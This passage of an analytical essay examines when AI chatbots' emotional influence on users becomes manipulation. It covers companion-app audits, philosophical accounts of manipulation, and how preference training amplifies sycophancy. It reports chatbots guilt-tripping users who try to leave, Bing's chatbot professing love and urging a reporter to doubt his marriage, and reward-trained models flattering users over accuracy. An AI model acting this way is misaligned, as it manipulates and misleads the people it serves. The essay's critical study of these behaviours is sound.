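# Manipulation or care: the ethics of AI systems that influence users' emotions

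## Emotional influence, care and manipulation: the basic terms

AI chatbots affect how their users feel. Some of these effects are accidental, while others result from companies' decisions about a model's training and personality, how it should handle a distressed user, or when to withdraw it. Emotional influence, in the broad sense, is any effect that an AI system or its developer's choices have on a user's feelings, intended or not. The ethical dispute is over when such influence becomes manipulation, and whether a company can defend it as care for the user.

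Two examples show the difficulty. In the leaving example, a woman talks most evenings to a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. She types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be hurt if she goes. She stays another twenty minutes. In the distancing example, a developer decides that some users have grown too attached to its chatbot. It makes the chatbot cooler towards them, with shorter answers and fewer endearments, and does not tell them. The developer sincerely believes that they will be better off. A man who has talked to the chatbot every day for a year notices only that it seems to have lost interest in him.

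Unlike the distancing example, which is a thought experiment, the leaving example has close counterparts in real products. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then send a goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, at rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a fifth of those 374 replies, or roughly one for every thirteen goodbyes on the five apps, implied that the user's departure would harm the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker presents as a wellness product, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to plead with users to stay. The audit is weaker evidence about motive. De Freitas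 and colleagues think that companies are exploiting the moment of departure, and companies that earn money from time spent on the app have a reason to. But a model that has learned from human fiction might also produce clingy characters without anyone asking for them.

### Who is responsible

Each example involves a developer that trains the model, a business that deploys it in a product, a user, and the model. One company often fills the first two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Users also have some influence on how a chatbot behaves. In a May 2026 survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 28% of the Americans who used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. On Character.ai, users write characters that other users then talk to.

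Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and that some influence has no identifiable human intention behind it. In the leaving example, nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's plea. The developer's choices are still the main object of moral judgment, because the developer decides what the training rewards, can test the model before release, and can look for patterns across many conversations, while each user sees only her own. A developer that learns its chatbot pleads with people who want to log off, and leaves the behaviour in place, has made a decision, whatever originally caused the behaviour. It is hard to blame the model, since it is at best uncertain whether it has the kind of intentions that blame requires.

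This can change with the facts. A business that writes a needy persona for someone else's general-purpose model is mostly responsible for that persona. A user who asked for a jealous character has less reason to complain than the woman who did not.

### Persuasion, pressure and paternalism

Persuading someone means openly giving them reasons they can weigh and reject. A friend who explains why they think you should see a doctor about a cough is persuading you. Persuasion can also involve emotion. The friend may be visibly worried, and that worry is some evidence that the cough is serious.

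A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing any option or making one much harder or more expensive to choose. The standard example, from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. A chat app that suggests a break after an hour does something similar. Coercion is force, or a threat so strong that no one could reasonably be expected to resist it. Chatbots have few means of coercion, though an app that threatened to delete a user's saved conversations unless she stayed would come close.

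Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, as when a salesperson invents a rival buyer. The plea in the leaving example is deceptive if the company intends it to convince the user that the chatbot suffers when she is away, and has no reason to believe this is true.

Manipulation is wrongful influence that is neither open persuasion nor force. It often involves deception, but it need not. A salesperson who sighs, truthfully, that he will miss his monthly target if you walk out has neither lied to you nor forced you to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail as common tactics. Philosophers disagree about which feature makes such influence wrongful, and most would rather keep moral judgment out of the definition, so that people can settle the facts before arguing about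 whether the influence is wrong. In ordinary speech, however, "manipulative" usually implies wrongdoing, so calling a chatbot's design manipulative in that sense states a conclusion that still needs an argument. The same caution applies to the audit of companion apps. Its most common category was making the user feel that she was leaving too soon, with lines such as "You're leaving already?" Friends often say this to each other, and it is not obvious that they do wrong.

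Some of the harder cases involve people who mean well. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 book on informed consent, describe a patient who is unconvinced about a medically necessary drug. The physician makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient feels intimidated, wants to stay on good terms, and agrees. Faden and her co-authors count this as manipulation, even though the physician may care a great deal about the patient and the drug may well work.

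Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without their agreement, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* breaks the idea into three conditions, and the distancing example tests all of them:

- *The act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.* This is the hardest to settle. The man can still type whatever he likes. But the entry counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, so a good deal turns on whether he has a right to know why his chatbot changed.
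- *The person has not consented.* He need not have objected, or even have known that anything was happening. The man in the example does not know.
- *The only reason for the act is a belief that it will benefit him.* Real companies fit this less neatly. A developer that cools its chatbot may be worried about its users and also about lawsuits.

These terms draw on two goods, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on beliefs, values and feelings that are their own. Wellbeing is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that popular use of the word leans towards health, while philosophers use it for how well a life is going for the person who lives it, which covers more than health or passing contentment. This difference matters whenever a developer offers a wellbeing rationale, the claim that it steers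 users' feelings or attachments for their health, safety or long-term good. In the distancing example, the developer may be thinking of the man's sleep and time with other people, while he may regard the conversations themselves as one of the better things in his life. Either could be wrong about how much the conversations add to his life.

Care is concern for someone's wellbeing that shows in how one treats them, and it does not rule out manipulation. Klenk notes that influence with a benign aim, such as improving emotional wellbeing, may still use manipulative means, and that a desirable goal does not remove the problem if the process bypasses the person's reasoning or consent. A therapist who fears that a client relies on her too heavily could become distant and hope that he stops coming, or she could tell him her concern and propose meeting less often. Telling him may hurt him just as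 much, but he would know her reasons and could dispute them.

### Why influence as such cannot be the wrong

Every chatbot reply has a tone, and every tone has some effect on the user's feelings, so no chatbot could follow a rule to leave users' feelings alone.

De Freitas and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they needed a harmless goodbye to compare with the manipulative ones. In their experiment, 1,161 American adults took part in a 15-minute session with a chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. The control group got a warm reply that told them to take care and wished them "a calm and peaceful day". A bare "Goodbye" would have been cold after that conversation, and silence even colder, so the experiment compared one emotional tone with another. People stayed for 16 seconds on average after the kind goodbye, and for 42 seconds after a plea that Jessie existed solely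 for them and needed them. Guilt did not explain the difference, although De Freitas and colleagues point out that one short chat with a stranger may be too little to produce much guilt. Among a sample of the people who kept writing after the plea, just over half wrote something polite and about a fifth pushed back.

Coldness is no safer as a default. A curt, factual reply to someone whose mother has just died is hurtful, and a developer that trained its model to answer everyone this way would be responsible for the hurt. The effect of a tone also depends on what came before it, which is a problem for any proposal to treat plain courtesy, like a bank clerk's, as the baseline and anything warmer or colder as influence. In the distancing example, the cool replies hurt the man because they follow a year of warmth, but a new user might not notice anything wrong with them.

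Deliberately choosing how to frame a decision can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudging argue that because she cannot avoid framing the decision, it is not manipulative to choose the frame deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this argument with the analogy of a crowded subway car. The passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still does wrong if he uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the closing doors.

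The same holds for chatbots. Any tone a chatbot takes will affect people, so nobody can fault a developer merely for that. But the developer in the leaving example had many other tones to choose from, so it cannot excuse the plea on the ground that every goodbye has a tone. An objection to either example needs a more specific basis. In the leaving example, the obvious candidates are the suggestion that the chatbot will suffer and the commercial interest in keeping the woman online. In the distancing example, the motive is good, and the obvious candidate is the secrecy.

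### From ELIZA to companion apps

People responded emotionally to chatbots well before any company set out to make them do so. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published an account of ELIZA, a program that searched a user's typed sentence for key words and rephrased it as a question or prompt. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so someone who mentioned her mother might be asked to say more about her family. Weizenbaum had built nothing into ELIZA to encourage attachment, but his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Her reaction disturbed him, and he became a prominent critic of giving computers roles such as psychotherapist.

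Emotion became a design goal in the 1990s, when Rosalind Picard, also at MIT, named the field of affective computing in a 1995 paper and a 1997 book. Researchers in the field worked on systems that could recognise a person's emotional state from signals such as facial expression, voice or skin conductance, and adjust to it. Many of the uses they had in mind were helpful, such as tutoring software that would register a student's frustration, but a system that can detect frustration can also be used to exploit it.

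Today's chatbots need no special sensors, because users tell them how they feel. Klenk describes the shift from programs that followed hand-written rules to generative models, which learn the structure of human expression from data and imitate it so well that people naturally experience the output as if someone had meant it, even if they don't believe the machine is conscious. He opens with the case of a woman whose chatbot friend of many years became forgetful and shallow until a fix arrived. A company can change a hosted chatbot overnight, and Klenk reports the phrase "update blues" for the grief that some users feel afterwards. Users of the companion app Replika described something like grief when the app removed erotic role-play, and OpenAI met similar protests over its model GPT-4o.

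Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional purposes depend on what surveys ask. The Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of American adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The share who get emotional support is about twice as high among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In May, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reported a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users, but this included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, as about two-thirds of the group had. Its results for narrower uses are close to Pew's. A fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely. One in ten seems the better estimate of how many American adults use chatbots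 for emotional support.

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to use chatbots, whether the chatbots had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. A developer considering making its chatbot less warm for users' own good would need to know which, because if loneliness came first, the change would take company away from people who have little of it.

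## What makes an emotional influence manipulative

The chatbot's plea in the leaving example works openly on the woman's guilt, while the cooler tone in the distancing example works on the man partly because he has not been told the reason for it. These look like different faults, so anyone who wants a single definition of manipulation has to say what they have in common or explain why only one of them counts. In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) starts from the observation that manipulation gets a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good advice often does that too, so a definition needs a further condition, and the main accounts disagree about what it should be.

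### Bypassing or subverting reason

Very little manipulation literally bypasses a person's reason, though it is commonly described that way. Such influence would never pass through the person's thinking at all, which is how people often imagine subliminal advertising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, guilt trips and nagging do not prevent deliberation, and their targets may think about them a great deal.

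A more careful version adds that a manipulator may subvert a person's reason instead of bypassing it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, sets out this combined view in order to attack it. By reason he means the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to compare options against one's own values, and to act on one's conclusions. The view looks strong in some cases. Suppose a man and a woman are on their way to a play that he does not want to see. He exploits her compulsive habit of checking the stove, and she turns back. She had decided to go and has not changed her mind about the play, but the compulsion stops her from acting on her decision. The woman in the leaving example is in a similar position if she has decided to sleep and a pang of guilt keeps her typing.

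In the strongest counterexample, Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself, and he does. James used only arguments, and Jacques reasoned well in following them. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons. The example depends on the intuition that James is manipulative, and some readers will think him wicked but not manipulative. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a milder case, in which a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Her voters reason well, but they would still have grounds to feel used.

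Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is difficult to apply to emotional appeals. If reason means cool calculation, every emotional appeal bypasses it, including a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Many critics of a sharp division between reason and emotion believe that reason includes emotion, but then the definition doesn't distinguish manipulative emotional appeals from other ones.

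### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should be appropriate to the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife, then stirs up suspicion and jealous rage that the facts don't support.

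For Noggle, the standards that count are the ones the manipulator accepts. Lying works in a similar way. A man who says the shop is shut while believing it is open has tried to deceive you, even if it turns out to be shut. This view has an awkward consequence for chatbots, because if a company's staff sincerely believed that their chatbot suffered when users left, its plea for users to stay would be a mistake and not manipulation. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer objective standards, under which the plea could still be manipulative even if the staff were sincere.

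Pressure is harder for this account to explain. Klenk imagines a husband, Mark, who is a terrible cook and tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, she believes nothing false and her alarm is appropriate, but his threat is still plainly emotional blackmail. In a 2025 book, Noggle extended his account to cover such cases, arguing that manipulative pressure works through another kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgment. This describes the woman in the leaving example well if she stays online while thinking that she ought to be asleep. It is less convincing for Carola, who may well judge that she should eat the lunch, given what Mark has threatened.

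### When an emotion fits its object

Despite that gap, Noggle's standards explain why appeals to emotion are not inherently manipulative. An emotion is a response to something and may or may not fit it. Fear, for example, fits danger. If a man tells a chatbot that he has a pain spreading from his chest to his arm, and its reply frightens him into calling an ambulance, his fear has helped him understand his situation better than a soothing reply would have.

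Guilt is fitting when a person has wronged someone. A woman who closes an app at bedtime has wronged nobody, unless her leaving can harm the program, and the company has given her no good reason to think it can. Some developers do take the possibility of AI feelings seriously. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model Claude, expresses uncertainty about whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. But even if a chatbot could suffer, it would not follow that ending a conversation makes it suffer. The same document permits Claude to appeal to emotions in ways that are "accurate and relevant", which is close to the idea that the emotion should fit the situation.

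Fit is also a matter of degree. Gorin describes officials who make frightening statements through a compliant media before pushing for a security bill that will tighten their hold on power. Even if the threat is real, they can frighten people far more than it warrants, and frightened people tend to give too much weight to anything that promises safety.

But an influence can be manipulative even when the emotion fits. In another of Klenk's cases, a politician makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents, expecting their anger to put off undecided voters. Their anger is reasonable, but he is using it. A companion app could use grief in a similar way if, after a user told it about her mother's death, it brought up her mother whenever she was about to log off. Her sadness would fit its object each time, but the timing would be objectionable. So although an unfitting emotion is good evidence of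 manipulation, a developer cannot rule out manipulation just by showing that the emotion fits.

### Hidden influence

Another account, in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how the person makes them. An influence is covert in this sense if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Their related article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with journalists' discovery that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". If a teenager sees an advertisement for a diet product at such a moment, she can read all of it but cannot learn from it why it appeared just then.

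Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden but explains its appeal well. Secrecy would clearly separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A mugger, for example, wants the victim to see the knife. If manipulation can also be open, it becomes hard to say how a manipulated person differs from someone who goes along willingly or someone who has no real choice.

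But many guilt trips are obvious to everyone involved, and so is a teenager's nagging for a new phone. Hidden influence can also be innocent, as when a nurse assisting at an operation affects the patient in ways he never notices. Some philosophers respond that manipulation requires the manipulator's real intentions to be hidden, even if the tactic is not. This helps with the leaving example, since the woman reads the plea but may not know about any commercial reason for it. It doesn't help with the teenager, whose intentions are obvious.

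Secrecy may not be the whole problem. If it were, the company in the leaving example could fix it with a notice on the sign-up page saying that its characters sometimes ask users to stay. But a user who had read the notice might still feel the same guilt at bedtime three months later.

### Pressure short of coercion

Some philosophers place influence on a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation in between. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a physician who lets a patient see that the physician will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. On this account, that is manipulation. The account best fits emotional blackmail such as Mark's, because the pressure explains what is wrong with it whether or not he is telling the truth.

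Manipulation does not require pressure, since Iago can trick Othello without putting him under any. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this, and claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people. Even that claim is too broad, because a union that announces a strike puts its employer under pressure short of coercion, and few people would call the announcement manipulative.

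Joel Rudinow suggested a narrower version in 1978, in which pressure is manipulative when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. This distinction is useful for companion apps. A chatbot that says "You're leaving already?" to everyone is applying a little ordinary social pressure. It is worse if a chatbot stores a user's story about a parent who walked out on her and draws on it when she says goodnight. But a company can aim at a weakness without personal details. If it markets an app to lonely people, it already knows something about what many of them will find hard to resist.

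### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. A persuader chooses a method because it helps you see your reasons, and would have chosen a different one if it did not. A manipulator chooses whatever works, which is sometimes a good argument. This is how Klenk explains the politician and the environment, since she would have replaced her argument with a slogan if the slogan had won more votes. He compares manipulation to bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that shows no concern for whether it is true, because a manipulator does not care whether an influence reveals reasons.

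There are two conditions, and an influence is manipulative if it fails either:

- *Motive.* The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the person.
- *Result.* The chosen method does reveal reasons to the person.

The condition about results seems too strict. A teacher who tries hard to explain something but confuses the class doesn't meet it, yet she hasn't manipulated anybody. The condition about motive is the important one, and influence can meet it without being dry or intellectual. A friend's tears, for example, may be the best evidence you get that you have hurt her, and Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can help someone recognise a reason.

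This account works especially well for software that tries out many messages and keeps the ones that hold people's attention longest, whether or not they give users a reason to stay. The software can do this without anyone having wanted to deceive or pressure users.

Klenk's account of manipulation covers too much. A father who sings to a frightened baby is not trying to show her any reasons, and neither is a friend who puts an arm around you at a funeral. Much of what people do to comfort one another would therefore count as manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents and lovers often manipulate in his sense. He holds that this is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion, and that it becomes harder to justify as a child grows up. His account thus identifies a broad class of influences, and deciding which of them are wrong requires a further judgment. If a company should have any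 influence on when an adult ends her evening, it should surely be by giving her reasons.

### Is a display of feeling already deceptive?

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it was in love with him, added a kissing emoji, and tried to convince him that he did not love his wife. In *Chatbots shouldn’t use emojis*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2023) calls such displays "doubly deceptive". A chatbot that sends a laughing emoji is not laughing and, unlike a person who fakes a laugh, is incapable of finding anything funny. People can also guess at one another's motives and hold one another to account for a lie, which they cannot do with a chatbot. Véliz thinks emojis are particularly manipulative because people respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face. She wants developers to keep chatbots from using emotive language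 and to make them noticeably different from humans.

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, focus on what the user understands. They call the illusion that a system understands one's feelings emotional plausibility, and they use emotional truth to mean the user's recognition that the system does not feel anything. A product that creates a strong illusion of understanding and does little to remind users that it feels nothing spreads what they call affective misinformation. In early 2025 one of them held ten prompted conversations with each of six chatbots, using messages such as "I'm feeling lonely", and found that warm, affirming language was normal across all six. Claude, for example, replied to a lonely user with "I'm here for you".

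The audit documents how the products behaved, and Bhat and Long do not claim that it shows what users came to believe. One of their examples is weaker than they suggest, because they treat text that appears gradually on the screen as a staged imitation of thinking, but language models do generate their replies piece by piece.

The obvious reply to both arguments is that users often know they are talking to an AI. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and a person can feel understood without believing that anything understands her. Bhat and Long themselves cite research in which schoolchildren called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, thinks companies should remove the illusion of personality from their chatbots, but she concedes that most people already know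 they are not talking to a human. Similarly, someone who cries at a death in a film does not believe the actor has died. Askell and Carlsmith rely on a similar idea when they distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view. Under their rules, Claude is not lying when it plays a character at a user's request.

This reply refutes the claim that every display of feeling deceives, but some users don't know they are talking to software. Luria mentions a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. People who know that a chatbot is software can still hold other false beliefs about it. A user might think that it minds when she leaves, or that it has missed her since yesterday. A developer that encourages these beliefs without any grounds for them is deceiving her, even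 if every screen is labeled "AI".

Luria also argues that disclosure cannot be enough because people respond to social cues automatically. That may be true, but an automatic feeling is not a false belief, so her point supports a charge of manipulation better than one of deception. A theatre audience watching an actress weep knows she is acting. If the management sent her out at the interval, still in tears, to beg them to buy more drinks, she would deceive nobody, but the audience would have good reason to object. Similarly, the woman in the leaving example can see through the chatbot's plea and still have good reason to object to it.

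Developers can avoid much of this problem without making their chatbots cold. As Luria points out, a companion can offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes."

### Intent when nobody wrote the message

Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt, and perhaps nobody at the company attempted anything. Some philosophers doubt that even human manipulation needs a deliberate plan. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others just by wanting their way and being reckless about how they get it, even if they are not aware of this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, but it is natural to say that she is manipulating her family.

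The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways philosophers could apply the concept of manipulation to machines. They could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. They could also say that software manipulates in some looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

Requiring intent for manipulation has an odd result. Suppose two women receive the same plea, word for word, one written by an employee and the other by a model that learned to make such pleas in training. Both women feel the same guilt and lose the same amount of sleep, but under this requirement only the woman who got the employee's plea can complain of manipulation.

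It makes more sense to ask how the behaviour came about. Suppose training rewards long conversations, and pleading with users makes conversations longer. Training will then make pleading more common, whether or not the pleas give anyone a good reason to stay. This is indifference to reasons in Klenk's sense, though it comes from a selection process rather than a person's motive. A developer could test for it by comparing the rewards for two messages that keep people online for equally long. One gives a real reason, such as reminding the user that she wanted to finish a job application tonight, and the other is an empty plea. If training rewards them equally, it is indifferent to reasons in this sense. Klenk suggests using causal models to detect manipulation.

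If the model instead pleads because it has imitated needy characters in novels, nothing selected the plea for its power to keep people online. The developer can then be faulted only for failing to look for the plea, or for finding it and doing nothing. A company that wrote the plea to increase its revenue deserves more blame than one that tested carelessly, even though the plea keeps the woman up just as late in both cases.

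### The disclosure test

No definition settles every case, so a rule of thumb is useful. In the constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith call it a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way that it "wouldn’t feel comfortable sharing", or that it expects the person to be upset to learn about. They wrote this for the model's own conduct, but the same test can apply to a company's design decisions. They define manipulation separately, as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", a version of the view that Gorin attacks.

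Under this test, some influence is manipulative even though it is not strictly hidden. The woman in the leaving example has seen the plea, but she would probably be upset to learn that the company kept it because it made people stay longer.

The test also raises false alarms. A man planning a surprise party misleads his wife about Saturday evening and does not want to tell her what he is doing. The test can allow for this by asking whether he would be comfortable telling her afterwards. It is harder to allow for a tired nurse who makes an effort to sound cheerful with a difficult patient. She has done nothing wrong, but she would rather not tell the patient, who might be hurt to find out.

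More seriously, the test can miss influence that has taught people not to mind it. Suppose a companion app tells a user for months that jealousy is a proof of love. She then learns that the company designed its jealous goodbyes to keep her online, and she finds this rather sweet. The goodbyes pass the test because the app has already changed the reaction that the test depends on. The influencer's reaction can be unreliable too. A shameless salesman is comfortable sharing everything, and a developer could train a model to be comfortable with almost any tactic. The test works better with people whom the influence has not reached. A company could describe the tactic to new users before they try the chatbot, or to people who stopped using it long ago.

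### The accounts applied to the two examples

Some philosophers think that manipulation is too varied to define. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, it matters less to define manipulation than to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. The various accounts of manipulation can all help with this, even though they cannot all be correct definitions.

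| Account | Leaving example | Distancing example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | She reads the plea and thinks about it, so it does not bypass her reason. It subverts it if guilt overrides her decision to sleep. | Probably yes. The cooler tone changes how he feels, and he has no chance to weigh the developer's reason for it. |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Yes, if the company wants her to feel a guilt that it knows does not fit. | Yes, if the developer wants him to think the chatbot has lost interest. Unclear if it merely foresees that he will. |
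| Hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability | Only in part. The plea is open, but any commercial reason for it is not. | Yes, if the developer is exploiting his sensitivity to coldness. He cannot easily discover the policy. |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes. Leaving now has an emotional cost. | Probably not. The coldness hurts, but he cannot end it by doing what the developer wants. |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the company or the training process chose the plea because it keeps people online. | Yes, if the developer chose coldness because it works. It had a reason that it could have given him. |
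| Disclosure test | Probably a red flag. She would dislike the commercial reason. | A red flag. The developer does not tell him, and he would probably be upset to learn why the chatbot changed. |

Both examples look manipulative on most of the accounts, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do little for the other. Suppose each company were completely open about what it was doing. The developer in the distancing example would tell the man that it thinks he relies too much on the chatbot, and that the chatbot's replies will be cooler from Monday. He might be angry and still have a complaint about paternalism, but he could argue with the decision or move to another product, and he would not spend weeks wondering why the chatbot seemed to have lost interest in him. That would remove most of the case for calling the change manipulative. Openness would do much less for the leaving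 example, where the company would have to remove the plea, because the guilt would still be unwarranted and the pressure would still be there.

### A good motive does not remove the charge

None of the main definitions of manipulation exempts influence that is good for the person. The developer in the distancing example sincerely wants the man to be better off, and that motive affects how much blame it deserves, but its influence can still be manipulative, as can that of a company that wants more screen time.

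In Klenk's example, a marketer who puts up an accurate poster about a new medicine is not manipulating the people who read it, even if the marketer doesn't care what happens to them. Someone who cares deeply about the outcome, but not about whether people reach it by seeing reasons, does seem manipulative. The developer that secretly makes its chatbot less warm is like this. Massimo Renzo explains that such treatment is disrespectful even when it is kind, because someone who manipulates you for your own good has adopted your happiness as a goal but does not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

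The guilt trip in the leaving example could also be used for a much better purpose. Suppose a recovering alcoholic tells his companion chatbot that he is going out to a bar, the chatbot replies that it will be hurt if he goes, and he stays in. Many people would be glad that it worked. They could still think that the chatbot should have reminded him of what he had said he wanted for himself, if that had been as likely to keep him at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner, and suggests that the friend's act may be right on balance while the manipulation still counts against it.

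Some philosophers deny that manipulation always counts against an act. Sarah Buss argues that it is common and often valuable in human life, and her main example is courtship. But in courtship both people usually know roughly what is going on, and each can manipulate the other. The man in the distancing example doesn't know what is going on and has no comparable influence over the developer. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. On her view, whether the distancing is wrong depends on whether the man has a right to know why his chatbot changed, and the developer's good intentions don't settle that either.

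## How developers shape what users feel

Whether an emotional influence is manipulative depends partly on how it came about. Developers can train a model on people's approval, describe in writing the character they want it to have, let it remember users, and write a farewell message for when a user tries to leave. They can also send sensitive messages to a different model or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers know what their farewell message says, but they may learn only after release what training on approval has taught a model.

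### Training on approval

A language model first learns from a huge quantity of text, and then from examples of good replies. In the next stage, the developer shows people pairs of replies to the same message and asks which they prefer. It uses their answers to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

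P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, while holding it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the tuned model follows the formula

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

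Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model would have given reply y before this stage, and π(y) is the probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the values are rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. The larger the β the developer chooses, the closer the model stays to its earlier behaviour and the less the scores change it.

Suppose a user writes that she has done nothing wrong but her sister has stopped answering her messages. One reply warmly agrees with her. Another is just as kind but asks how her sister might describe the last few months. If raters prefer the validating reply 60 to 40, then σ(gap) = 0.6, so the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the model gave the two replies equally often before tuning, the tuned model's odds in favour of the validating reply are exp(ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about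 58 to 1, so it gives that reply about 98% of the time.

Four raters in ten preferred the question about the sister, but users will now almost never see it. With β at 1, the model would have validated the user 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it would validate the user 88% of the time even if raters had split 55 to 45. At that setting, the 60 to 40 preference would raise the figure above 85% even if the model had originally validated the user in only one reply out of ten. Real training only approximates the formula. Rafailov and colleagues' own method doesn't use a separate reward model, but it is designed to produce the same result, so switching to it would not solve the problem.

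Raters' scores show which reply they preferred, but not why. A rater may choose validation because it seems kinder, or because the user's problem resembles her own. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how such preferences can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. For these prompts, when they had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common as the number of replies grew.

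On the other prompts, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer, so in this test training on approval favoured the truth more often than flattery. But raters could look up the answers to these questions. I expect their sympathies to matter more when there is no answer to look up, such as who is at fault in a quarrel between two sisters.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. They prove that this penalty makes the smallest change to the tuned model that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example of the sisters, a penalty of ln 1.5 would restore the even split. But the developer would need software that can detect when a user is wrong, and the user in this example may be right about her sister.

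The developer chooses the raters, their instructions, the value of β and the weight of any other goals. The user sees none of these choices, only a chatbot that seems to be on her side. Developers usually want some of that warmth, but training can magnify a modest preference for it to excess.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

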